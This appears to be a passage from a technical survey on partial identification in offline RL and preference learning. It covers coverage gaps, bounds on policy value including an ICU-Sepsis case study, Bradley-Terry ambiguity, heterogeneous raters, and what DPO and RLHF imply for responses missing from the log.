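A developer usually wants to choose a policy as well as evaluate one, and gaps in the data can leave the best choice undetermined. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The logging policy always takes the first, which has reward 0. Training favors high reward but penalizes departures from the logging policy. The penalty is a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, so it discourages new actions without ruling them out. With a penalty weight of one half, the best policy takes the second action half the time if that action's reward is 1 and never if it is 0, but the log is identical in both cases.

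Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses to this problem: restricting the actions, extrapolating the reward, and restricting the policies. Extrapolation comes in two versions.

| Approach | Treatment of uncovered responses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the actions | The policy may never give them | Rules out good responses that the log happens to lack |
| Extrapolate conservatively | They receive the lowest possible reward | Discourages good and bad ones alike |
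| Extrapolate by regression | They receive a fitted model's prediction | The prediction error is unknown |
| Restrict the policies | Their total probability may not exceed a limit κ | Someone has to choose κ |

Restricting the actions to responses the log covers makes q zero, so the value of any remaining policy is identified, but it requires checking the logging policy's probabilities whenever the new policy acts. Conservative extrapolation is a simple form of pessimism. Extrapolating by regression gives a bias equal to the average prediction error on uncovered responses, weighted by how often the policy gives them. Even *doubly robust* estimators, which combine predictions with importance weights, have this bias, because they rely on the prediction alone where the log has no support. If ratings range from 0 to 1, limiting q to κ = 0.05 keeps the uncertainty in the policy's value to at most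 0.05.

To compare the approaches, Sachdeva and colleagues made logs from a set of labeled images and a set of credit-card transactions, and set any action probability below 1% to zero. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because it often excluded the best one. Regression extrapolation generally did better than conservative extrapolation, and the doubly robust estimator was among the best methods when the fitted model was good. When that model had fewer input features, every method that relied on it did much worse. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting the policies, because this did well throughout and needed no fitted model.

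RLHF resembles a mixture of two of these approaches. The reward model extrapolates by regression, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. But the penalty does not cap the probability of responses missing from the log, because the reference policy may already give them high probability.

### When one uncovered step leads to others

Treating a whole response as one action works for a single answer. In a long conversation or a task with many steps, an uncovered action can also lead to situations that don't appear in the log. An agent that takes uncovered actions 1% of the time will take at least one in about 63% of 100-step tasks, and without further assumptions, the logged data don't constrain what happens after that.

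*Bellman–Whitney Envelopes* (Saravanan and Salla, 2026) extends the smooth bounds to this setting. Its recursion works backward from the last step, using each step's bounds to compute those for the step before. If the log covers an action, the action's value must equal the immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes next (the Bellman equation). The Lipschitz condition then extends the bounds from covered actions to the rest, as in the one-step case. With only one step, the recursion gives exactly the smooth interval described above. With more steps, it gives the exact identified interval under a further condition, roughly that the unknown values at different steps can vary independently.

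The same method sorts actions into certifiably good, certifiably bad and intrinsically ambiguous. In a simplified example, an agent has to free up disk space. The value of asking the user first lies in [0.7, 0.8], and the value of deleting files without a backup lies in [0.1, 0.3]. If these were the only options, asking would be certifiably good and deleting certifiably bad. But suppose the agent could also move the files to an archive, an option the data does not cover, with a value in [0.6, 0.9]. Deleting is still certifiably bad, but asking and archiving are both ambiguous, and more data of the same kind would not show which is better.

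### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

The most detailed test of such bounds so far uses ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark for learning methods built from hospital records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. It has 713 patient states with 25 possible treatments in each, and a policy's value is the share of patients who survive. The benchmark's developers estimated a treatment's effect in a state only if doctors had given it there more than 20 times. They had to fill in the remaining 15,587 of the 17,825 state-treatment combinations, or 87%.

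The software offers two rules for rarely given treatments. Under the *mean rule*, such a treatment works like the average of the state's well-recorded treatments. Under the *terminate rule*, a patient who receives one dies. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) reports that a policy that picks treatments at random has a value of 0.78 under the mean rule, about the same as the doctors' policy, and 0.01 under the terminate rule.

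Their *bracketing theorem* turns the two rules into bounds on a policy's value. Death is the worst outcome in the benchmark, so replacing every rare treatment with death cannot raise that value, and the terminate rule gives a lower bound whatever the rare treatments do. The mean rule gives an upper bound if those treatments have *no hidden benefit*, meaning that giving one and then continuing with the policy is no better on average than giving the well-recorded treatments instead. This would hold, for example, if rare treatments worked like the usual ones but added some risk of death. Under this assumption, which nobody can check from the benchmark's data, every value between the two bounds is possible, so the interval is sharp.

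Without the assumption, the upper bound is the terminate value plus the probability that the policy gives at least one rare treatment. As before, the width between the bounds is the probability of leaving the log's support times the range of outcomes.

| Policy | Chance of giving a rare treatment | Terminate rule | Mean rule | Upper end with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |
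| Doctors | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| BCQ, a standard learning method | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| BCQ, well-recorded treatments only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |

Alif and colleagues certify that one policy beats another when its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. They trained 50 policies on each of 50 simulated data sets and compared them in pairs. Among pairs in which at least one policy might give a rare treatment, they could certify a winner in only 6.6% without the assumption and 46.3% with it. In a separate set of 19 policies, unrestricted BCQ ranks third under the mean rule, but they could not certify that it beats any other policy. Without the assumption, they could not certify that any of the policies beats the random one.

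The 6.6% is a cautious count because the test compares one policy's worst case with the other's best case, as if the same treatment could be fatal under one policy and curative under the other. Some pairs with overlapping intervals may have the same order whatever effects the rare treatments have, as in the earlier example of two policies with a gap of exactly 0.09.

For claims that need the assumption, Alif and colleagues report a *breakdown value*, which is how much hidden benefit it takes to overturn the claim, as a fraction of the largest possible. In the 90% example, no hidden benefit would mean that the uncovered responses average at most 0.8, like the covered ones, so the upper end falls from 0.82 to 0.80. A fully covered rival worth 0.81 is then better. That claim fails if the uncovered responses average 0.9, halfway between 0.8 and the maximum of 1, so its breakdown value is 0.5.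 In ICU-Sepsis, half of the claims that needed the assumption had breakdown values of 0.09 or less. Allowing a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit cut the certified share from 46.3% to 24.9%.

The researchers checked the method on a sepsis simulator whose true dynamics they knew. When they used the true effects of the well-recorded treatments, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. Of these, 110,330 did not need the assumption and could not have been wrong, so only the other 41,907 were a real test. In artificial environments where rare actions had hidden benefits, 2,342 of the 3,459 claims that relied on the assumption were wrong. The breakdown value identified most of the unsafe claims, and only 3% of claims with a value above 0.5 were wrong.

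Estimating the effects of the well-recorded treatments from a finite log caused more trouble. With these estimates, about 11% of certified claims on the sepsis simulator were wrong, mostly in comparisons between policies that stayed within the log's support. Confidence sets that fully accounted for the estimation error were too wide to certify any claims.

ICU-Sepsis is a clinical benchmark with a fixed table of states and treatments, so its percentages do not transfer to language models, but the reporting method does. A developer who evaluates a model with a reward model has also filled in the missing ratings by a rule, and could report how the result changes if uncovered responses receive the lowest rating instead. The no-hidden-benefit assumption is harder to apply to language models, because developers often train a model in the hope that it will find better responses than those in the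 log. Text also has no clear equivalent of "more than 20 times in that state", and people may disagree about how bad the worst response could be.

### Hidden confounding

A policy's value can be unidentified even when the log covers every response, if something missing from the log affected both the choice of response and its rating. This is called *hidden confounding*. Suppose human experts wrote the logged answers after seeing a customer's account history, which the log omits. If they offered refunds mainly to customers who were entitled to them, a model that offers refunds to everyone would do worse than the ratings suggest. The problem does not arise if a model wrote the responses from the recorded prompt alone. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, bound the value by assuming that the hidden factor changes the odds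 of any action by at most a factor Γ. With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and the bounds widen as Γ grows. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a similar sensitivity analysis to choose a policy. Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive bounds that allow for both confounding and missing support. Bounds that allow only for missing support can fail badly when there is hidden confounding. Alif and colleagues hid simulated patients' diabetes status from the benchmark but not from the simulated doctors, and 43.7% of the certified comparisons were wrong.

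## What do pairwise preferences reveal about the reward?

The bounds so far assume that the log holds a numerical rating for every covered response. A log of preference pairs records only which response the judge chose, so it reveals less about the reward, even for responses that judges have seen thousands of times.

### Only differences count

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Take any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the reward of every response to that prompt. It cancels:

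σ([r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

In the medicine example, A beats B 73% of the time. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit this rate, as do 101 and 100, or −99 and −100. The log shows that A is better than B, but both could be excellent or both harmful. Because c(x) can differ between prompts, the log also doesn't show which prompts the model answers well.

A preference log therefore leaves a policy's value undetermined even if it covers every response the policy gives. It can still determine the difference in value between two policies, because both answer the same prompts and c(x) adds the same amount to each policy's value. The shift also leaves the best policy in RLHF unchanged, because it multiplies the weight of every response to x by exp(c(x)/β), and dividing by Z(x) cancels this factor.

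Judges could also compare a response to one prompt with a response to another, which would fix the amounts c(x) relative to one another. In the experiments of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), such comparisons improved reward models, especially when the responses to a single prompt were similar. They make sense only if judges apply one scale of reward to all prompts, an assumption that *Reviving The Classics* (2025) states explicitly. Even then, one constant for the whole log remains unknown, but labels on single responses can supply it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model in which each reward has a mean and a spread, though only for responses in the support of the data.

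### The log as a graph

The comparisons for a prompt form a graph in which each response is a node and an edge joins any two responses that judges have compared. In a large log, each edge gives the difference in reward between its two responses. These differences add up along a path, so the log determines the reward gap between any two connected responses. A group of nodes connected in this way is a *component*. The log does not determine reward gaps between components, because adding a constant to every reward in one component does not change the preference probability for any compared pair. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that each component needs its own reference point.

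In the medicine example, A and B form one component and H is an isolated node. Rewards of 1, 0 and −10 for A, B and H fit the log perfectly, and so do 1, 0 and +10. Unlike ratings, Bradley-Terry rewards have no lowest or highest value, so the reward of H relative to A could be any number. Any limit on it has to come from an assumption. For example, if we assume that the rewards of any two responses to this prompt differ by at most 5, then H is at most 5 below A and at most 5 above B, so its reward relative to A is between −5 and 4.

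Real logs consist of many small components. The LLM-jp-4 log compares only one pair of the four responses to each prompt, so each prompt has one edge and two isolated nodes. A reward model connects these components only through the parameters it shares across all prompts and responses, which relies on the assumption that reward carries over from one text to another.

*Ranking with Features* (2018) shows how shared features can connect separate components. Suppose the reward is w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × danger, where A is accurate, H is dangerous, and B is neither. Comparisons of A and B reveal that w₁ is 1 but nothing about w₂, because neither response is dangerous. In general, comparisons cannot detect changes to the weights of features on which the compared responses never differ, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out for linear rewards. Comparisons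 of safe and dangerous answers to another prompt would determine w₂, and therefore the reward of H, if danger has the same weight for both prompts.

### Connecting H to the rest

Without such features, one comparison linking H to A or B would be enough to determine the reward gap between H and A. Suppose judges also compare B with H, and B wins 95% of the time. The reward gap between B and H is then ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Adding the gap of about 1.0 between A and B puts H about 3.9 below A, so A should beat H about 98% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

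With 100 comparisons on each link, the standard error of the gap between A and H is about 0.5. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, analyze such errors by treating the graph as an electrical network in which every comparison is a wire. The main term of their error bound grows with the square root of the resistance between two responses. Resistances in series add, so a chain of ten equally well-sampled links gives roughly three times the error of one link. Extra routes between the same two responses reduce the error.

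A finite estimate also requires H to win at least one comparison. Han and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that a unique, finite best fit exists only if one can get from any response to any other by following wins. If H loses every comparison, lowering its reward always improves the fit, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. Such a log can still give a one-sided bound. If H loses all 20 comparisons with B, we can be 95% confident that its reward is at least 1.8 below B's.

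The chain also relies heavily on the Bradley-Terry model. Judges might prefer A to B because it is accurate, B to H because it is safe, and H to A because it sounds confident. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle like this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain the limitation by counting: n responses have n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates, but the model has only n − 1 free rewards to fit them with. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats H 95% of the time, the conclusion about A and H depends on what one assumes:

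| Assumption | How often A beats H |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 95% to 100% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 98% |

Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry model. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats H, then A's win rate against H is at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. Testing either assumption would require judges to compare A with H directly, so a log that contains only comparisons of A with B and B with H is not enough.

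### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not it holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they get. They start from the *conditional preference distribution*, which is simply the win rate for each pair:

ω(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = P(x, y₁ wins, y₂ loses) / [P(x, y₁ wins, y₂ loses) + P(x, y₂ wins, y₁ loses)]

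This needs no assumption about rewards, but it has a value only for pairs that judges compare. For A and H it is zero divided by zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimizing

average over logged pairs of KL(true win rate ‖ win rate implied by the rewards).

The fit finds the rewards whose implied win rates are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the log. If the model holds, the fit recovers the true win rates for the logged pairs. Otherwise, comparing different pairs can change the fitted rewards even when the judges' preferences stay the same.

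To test this, they simulated preferences among 16 items and then added cycles that left the best-fitting rewards unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted rewards approached the same target with and without cycles. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with them.

The model always holds if the winner and the loser of each pair come independently from two sources. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of the density ratio between the sources. A developer can create such a dataset by pairing answers from a strong and a weak model and always marking the strong model's answer as the winner. But the reward measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, which may not be what users want. If neither model ever writes H, the data still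 don't determine H's reward.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues find that, with a finite log, how well the fitted rewards order new pairs depends on margin and connectivity. The *margin* is the true difference in reward between two responses, and an error smaller than the margin cannot reverse their order. *Connectivity* measures how well the logged comparisons constrain the rewards of the test responses. For any two candidate reward functions, we can divide their average squared disagreement about the logged reward gaps by the variance of their difference over the test responses. The connectivity degree is the smallest such ratio. It is zero if two candidates can give the same reward gap for every logged pair but different gaps between test responses. The bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

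When each response's reward can vary independently and the test weights all responses equally, connectivity depends only on the comparison graph. It equals the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. In the medicine example, connectivity is 0 when judges compare only A with B. It rises to 1.5 if half the comparisons are of B with H, and to 3 if judges compare all three pairs equally often.

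In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model was a linear function of embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they tested every model on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

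| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many safety comparisons and cover the test's general instructions less well. SHP gave better results than either despite its smaller margins. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. Another reward model labeled the test pairs, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. The connectivity figures also depend on the reward being linear in the embeddings. A more flexible reward model can only have the same connectivity or less, because it allows more reward functions that match on the log but differ elsewhere.

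### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Whether an undetermined reward matters depends on what it is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test. Let f(r) be the data that a reward function r would produce with unlimited samples, and let g(r) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if

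f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂) for all reward functions r₁ and r₂.

In other words, all the rewards that fit the data must lead to the same answer. Applied to the medicine example, the test gives different results for different uses:

| Use of the reward | Does the unknown c(x) matter? | Does the unknown reward of H matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between A and B | No | No |
| Finding the best of A, B and H | No | Yes |
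| Comparing the values of two policies | No | Only if they give H with different probabilities |
| Deciding whether A is good enough to send at all | Yes | No |

Skalse and colleagues study tasks with many steps, in which judges compare *trajectories*, which are whole sequences of states and actions. If the judges' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. The remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, the comparisons may not reveal a bonus for entering a state if there is an equal penalty for leaving it, because the two cancel over a whole trajectory. This result assumes that judges compare every possible pair of trajectories, so it does not help with a response like H.

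Judges who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the reward than judges who never do. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons, we can infer how far apart they are, but if A wins every time, we learn only that A is better. The order alone is not always enough to determine what an agent should do. If the agent must choose between a sure B and a gamble that leads to either A or H, the right choice depends on how much worse H is.

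A harmless ambiguity in the reward can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and the data show only its average reward, 0.5. The outcomes could be worth 1 and 0, or 10 and −9. The difference doesn't matter while the outcomes remain equally likely. But if the action always leads to the second outcome after deployment, its reward could be 0 or −9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data show only such averages, an action's learned reward can take any value in a new environment where its outcomes have different probabilities. Expert demonstrations often have this limitation. Comparisons of whole trajectories avoid it because judges see the outcomes, but these comparisons provide no information about events that could not happen in the training environment.

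Feedback on a chatbot is often closer to the case with averages, since judges see a response but not what users do with it. Suppose judges assume that 90% of readers are adults and 10% are children, and they rate an answer that gives doses 0.8 higher than a vague one. The answer could be 0.8 better for everyone, or 1 better for adults and 1 worse for children. The difference matters for an app for parents, though not for a general chatbot. The reward of H can also start to matter without any retraining, if a sampling cutoff has kept the model from ever giving H and someone then runs the same model without the cutoff.

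Economists who infer preferences from people's choices have found the same pattern. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some predictions about new situations hold for every reward that fits the data, while others depend on the assumptions.

### Raters who disagree

So far all the judges have shared one reward function. If their reward functions differ, even A and B may be impossible to rank. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no method can use anonymous comparisons, however many there are, to learn to rank responses by their average reward across users. This can happen with only two responses and two types of user.

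For instance, a 73% win rate for A fits a population in which everyone puts A ahead by 1, but also one in which 80% of people put A ahead by 2.4 and the other 20% put B ahead by 20. The average gap is 1 in favor of A in the first population and 2.1 in favor of B in the second. We cannot tell the two apart from the comparisons because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who puts B ahead by 5 already chooses it more than 99% of the time, so widening the gap to 20 barely changes the win rate.

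RLHF and DPO still produce a ranking from such data. Shirali and colleagues, building on earlier work, show that as the log grows, this ranking approaches the order given by the *Borda count*, the probability that a random rater prefers a response to a random alternative from the log. That order can favor mediocre responses. Suppose one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries can then have the highest Borda count but the lowest average reward.

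The Borda count also depends on how often each alternative appears in the log. In one of their examples with three responses, raising the share of the third from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing these frequencies could alter the ranking in 306 of them and the top choice in 136.

If the log records which judgments came from the same person, developers can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and partly correct for that variation. If every type of user labels every pair, they can learn the average reward's ranking. Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types of user who preferred different lengths. Their method, which learns only from labels on which all three types agree, raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They prove that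 with more than three types, no consistent method of this kind can use the remaining labels. They also stress that using the average is a social choice, since a policymaker might want to give some groups more weight.

Unclear instructions can cause a similar problem. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) shows that if the labels do not reveal which reading of an instruction the judge followed, more labels will not settle the question.

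### An unknown link between reward and choice

Inferring a reward gap of 1 from a 73% win rate means assuming that a logistic curve relates the two. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) replaces this curve with an unknown increasing function, called the *link*. If the log contains only A and B, any positive reward gap is then consistent with the 73% win rate.

Comparing more responses can reveal the shape of the link between reward gaps and win rates, because reward gaps add up. Suppose response A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. The two reward gaps must be equal whatever the link, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. A's win rate against C then shows what the link does to a doubled gap. Kallus proves that with at least three responses and varied enough comparisons, the data determine the rewards up to a shift for each prompt and one overall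 scale. The unknown scale matters if developers fix the penalty weight β, but not if they fix how far the policy may move from the reference policy, because doubling every reward then leaves the best policy unchanged.

In the earlier chain, where A beats B 73% of the time and B beats H 95% of the time, the link hardly changes the prediction that A beats H. The predicted rate is 98% with a logistic curve, 99% with a normal curve, and 96% with a Cauchy curve, which has much heavier tails. But the link greatly affects how bad H appears to be. The gap between B and H is about three times the gap between A and B with the logistic or normal curve, and about seven times with the Cauchy curve. Without the comparisons of B and H, we could not learn anything about H with any link. Kallus's guarantees likewise require the comparisons to cover the responses that the reference policy gives, including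 H.

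## What does preference training require of the policy on uncovered responses?

Comparisons of A with B do not determine the reward of H, but a policy trained on them will still give H some probability. Under DPO, the comparisons hardly restrict this probability. Under RLHF, they restrict it only if the developer also limits the score that the reward model can give H.

### The policies that minimize the DPO loss

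DPO treats a policy as if it were a reward model. The *implicit reward* of a response is f(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the loss depends only on differences between implicit rewards. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ with probability p. In a large log, this pair's average contribution to the loss is

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(Δ)), where Δ = f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂).

This is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, so that the win rate implied by the policy equals the true one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Δ is then the true reward gap. If the policy is flexible enough to fit every pair, each compared pair therefore gives one equation:

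π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β)

Each equation fixes a ratio between the probabilities of covered responses, and none contains an uncovered response. Uncovered responses are tied to the others only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Kim and colleagues state the consequence as a lemma: if a policy minimizes the DPO loss, so does any policy made by multiplying the probabilities of all covered responses to a prompt by the same factor and spreading the remaining probability over the uncovered responses in any way. The factor can be any positive number that keeps the covered total at or below 1.

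In the medicine example with β = 1, A must be (0.6/0.399) × e, or about 4.09, times as likely as B. All four of these trained policies meet that condition:

| Policy | A | B | H | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, before training | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.693 |
| Trained, H never given | 0.803 | 0.197 | 0 | 0.582 |
| Trained, H unchanged | 0.803 | 0.196 | 0.001 | 0.582 |
| Trained, H given half the time | 0.402 | 0.098 | 0.500 | 0.582 |
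| Trained, H given almost always | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.990 | 0.582 |

The identified set for the probability of H runs from 0 to just below 1. It excludes 1 only because A and B need some probability for their ratio to exist. The set is sharp, since every value in it gives the same minimal loss. A million more comparisons of A with B would make the estimate of 4.09 more precise but would not change the last column.

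The lemma's single factor also assumes that comparisons connect all the covered responses. If judges compared A only with B and C only with D, the loss would fix the ratio within each pair but not how much probability each pair gets. Each connected component of the comparison graph then has its own free factor.

In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap as one constraint on two probabilities. In their example, the reference policy gives the winner of a pair a probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01, and the target win rate is 10/11. With β = 1, the loss is minimal whenever the winner is 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. In the first case, the total probability of responses outside the pair falls from 97% to 58%. In the second, it rises to 99.9%, and the winner becomes 20 times less likely than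 before training.

Even for covered responses, the loss depends on the policy's probabilities relative to those of the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy had given A a probability of 0.09 and B 0.9. With the same preferences and β = 1, A would have to be only 0.27 times as likely as B, so the trained model would still usually give the worse answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, warn that a policy can lower the DPO loss in this way while favoring the response that judges disliked. They acknowledge that the exact RLHF solution can do so too, because its penalty also keeps the policy close to a bad reference. Lowering β to 0.1 would fix this case, because A would then have to be about 2,200 times as likely as B.

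*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, a 2026 analysis of where preference pairs come from, raises a formal objection to this argument. It proves that the DPO loss has exactly one minimizer if the reference policy and the source of the log both give every response a positive probability. A language model without truncation meets that condition, so unlimited comparisons would eventually determine the probability of H as well. But for any log that developers could collect, the lemma, with effective support in place of support, describes the situation better than this result does.

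### Logs with one judgment per pair

The ratio of 4.09 comes from a win rate of 73%, which takes many judgments of the same pair to measure. Real logs often hold only one judgment per pair, so the observed win rate is 100% and the fitted reward gap grows without limit.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out which policies minimize the loss when no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability freely. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the losing responses go to zero and each winner keeps some positive probability, however small. The minimizers include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses that never appeared in training. Raising β can slow the approach to such a policy but does not change the end point.

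The assumptions are simple, but Fisch and colleagues argue that they are close to practice, where a prompt has one or a few annotations and the model has billions of parameters. The problem is partly a shortage of data. Repeated judgments of each pair would make the ratio finite again, but they would not restrict the responses outside the pairs.

### What RLHF adds

RLHF has an exact solution for any given reward, so H gets a definite probability as soon as the reward model gives it a score. Let r_A, r_B and r_H be the three scores. The odds of H in the trained policy are

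π*(H)/[1 − π*(H)] = 0.001 · exp(r_H/β) / [0.6 · exp(r_A/β) + 0.399 · exp(r_B/β)].

Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the differences between them, so we can set r_B to 0. The comparisons then imply that r_A is 1. Nothing in the log determines r_H.

The range for the probability of H therefore depends on what we assume about its score:

| Assumption about the score of H | Probability of H, β = 1 | Probability of H, β = 0.1 |
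|---|---|---|
| None | Anything between 0 and 1 | Anything between 0 and 1 |
| Within 5 of B's score | 0.0000033 to 0.068 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁹ to almost exactly 1 |
| No higher than A's score | Up to 0.0013 | Up to 0.0017 |
| Equal to B's score | 0.00049 | 0.000000076 |

Without an assumption about the score, RLHF constrains the probability of H no more than DPO does. Any probability of H strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal for some score. For example, at β = 1, H gets half of the total probability if its score is 7.6 above B's. The narrower range in the second row comes entirely from the limit on the score, and DPO would have the same range if the developer placed the same limit on DPO's implicit rewards.

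The effect of the limit depends on β. If the score can vary over a range of width w, the log odds of H can vary over a range of width w/β. Here w is 10, so the highest possible odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the lowest at β = 1, and e¹⁰⁰ times the lowest at β = 0.1. A β of 0.1 is not unusual. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, use 0.1 in one comparison of training methods and values as low as 0.003 in another. At β = 0.1, H gets half of the total probability if the reward model scores it only 0.64 above A.

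Assuming that H scores no higher than A gives a better bound than assuming a limit on the size of scores. H's probability then cannot exceed 0.0017 at any β, because the exponential raises A at least as much as H. But the assumption has to hold for the reward model's scores, not the true reward. A pharmacist's certainty that H is worse than A does not affect training unless the reward model ranks them the same way. Developers can guarantee a limit on the size of scores by clipping them, but they have to rely on the reward model to generalize correctly when it ranks a response nobody rated. If they already know about H, they can check its ranking by running the reward model on it.

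Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the policies RLHF can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers commonly used for the second step of RLHF.) In their example, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of 0, and the log contains one comparison between the first two. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but RLHF can't produce it because RLHF multiplies each reference probability by some factor, which leaves the third response at 0.

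The example depends on the reference policy giving the third response zero probability. If that probability is even slightly above zero, a high enough score makes 0.9 possible under RLHF too. Sampling cutoffs produce zeros, but usually only if developers keep the cutoff when they define the reference policy. So in practice, RLHF's advantage comes less from the theorem than from reward models that give moderate scores.

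Xu and colleagues also trained policies with both methods on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the log covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too high, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low in the RLHF policy. How well the penalty does this depends on β and the size of the error, as in the table above.

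### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues asked in 2024 how well the data must cover the possible responses to guarantee that each method finds a good policy. They measure a policy's quality by the RLHF objective, with the true reward in place of the fitted one, and they assume that the logged responses come from the reference policy.

*Global coverage* means that no policy gives any response more than C times the probability that the reference policy gives it. Since a policy can give any one response a probability of 1, every response must have a reference probability of at least 1/C. In the medicine example, C is 1,000. For text, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ responses of ten tokens, so at least one of them has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ or less, and C must be at least 10⁵⁰.

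*Local coverage* requires a limit on the density ratio only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy. This condition is weaker because it excludes policies farther from the reference.

The counterexample for DPO uses three responses, of which the reference policy covers only the first two. Earlier examples relied on a 100% win rate or an arbitrarily large error in the implicit reward. Song and colleagues allow neither, and assume that the implicit reward's average squared error on the covered responses is at most ε. If the implicit reward of both covered responses is too low by √ε, each one's probability is exp(−√ε/β) times what it should be, and the remaining probability must go to the third response.

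With ε = 0.01, the error is only 0.1 on each covered response. The third response gets 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%, at β = 1, and 63% at β = 0.1. Because its reference probability is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. If the reference probability were 10⁻⁵⁰ instead, the third response would still get 9.5% at β = 1, but it would add only about 11 to the KL divergence.

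Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, also object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output such a policy. The counterexample shows only that the loss does not exclude it. Whether training produces such a policy depends on the network and the optimizer.

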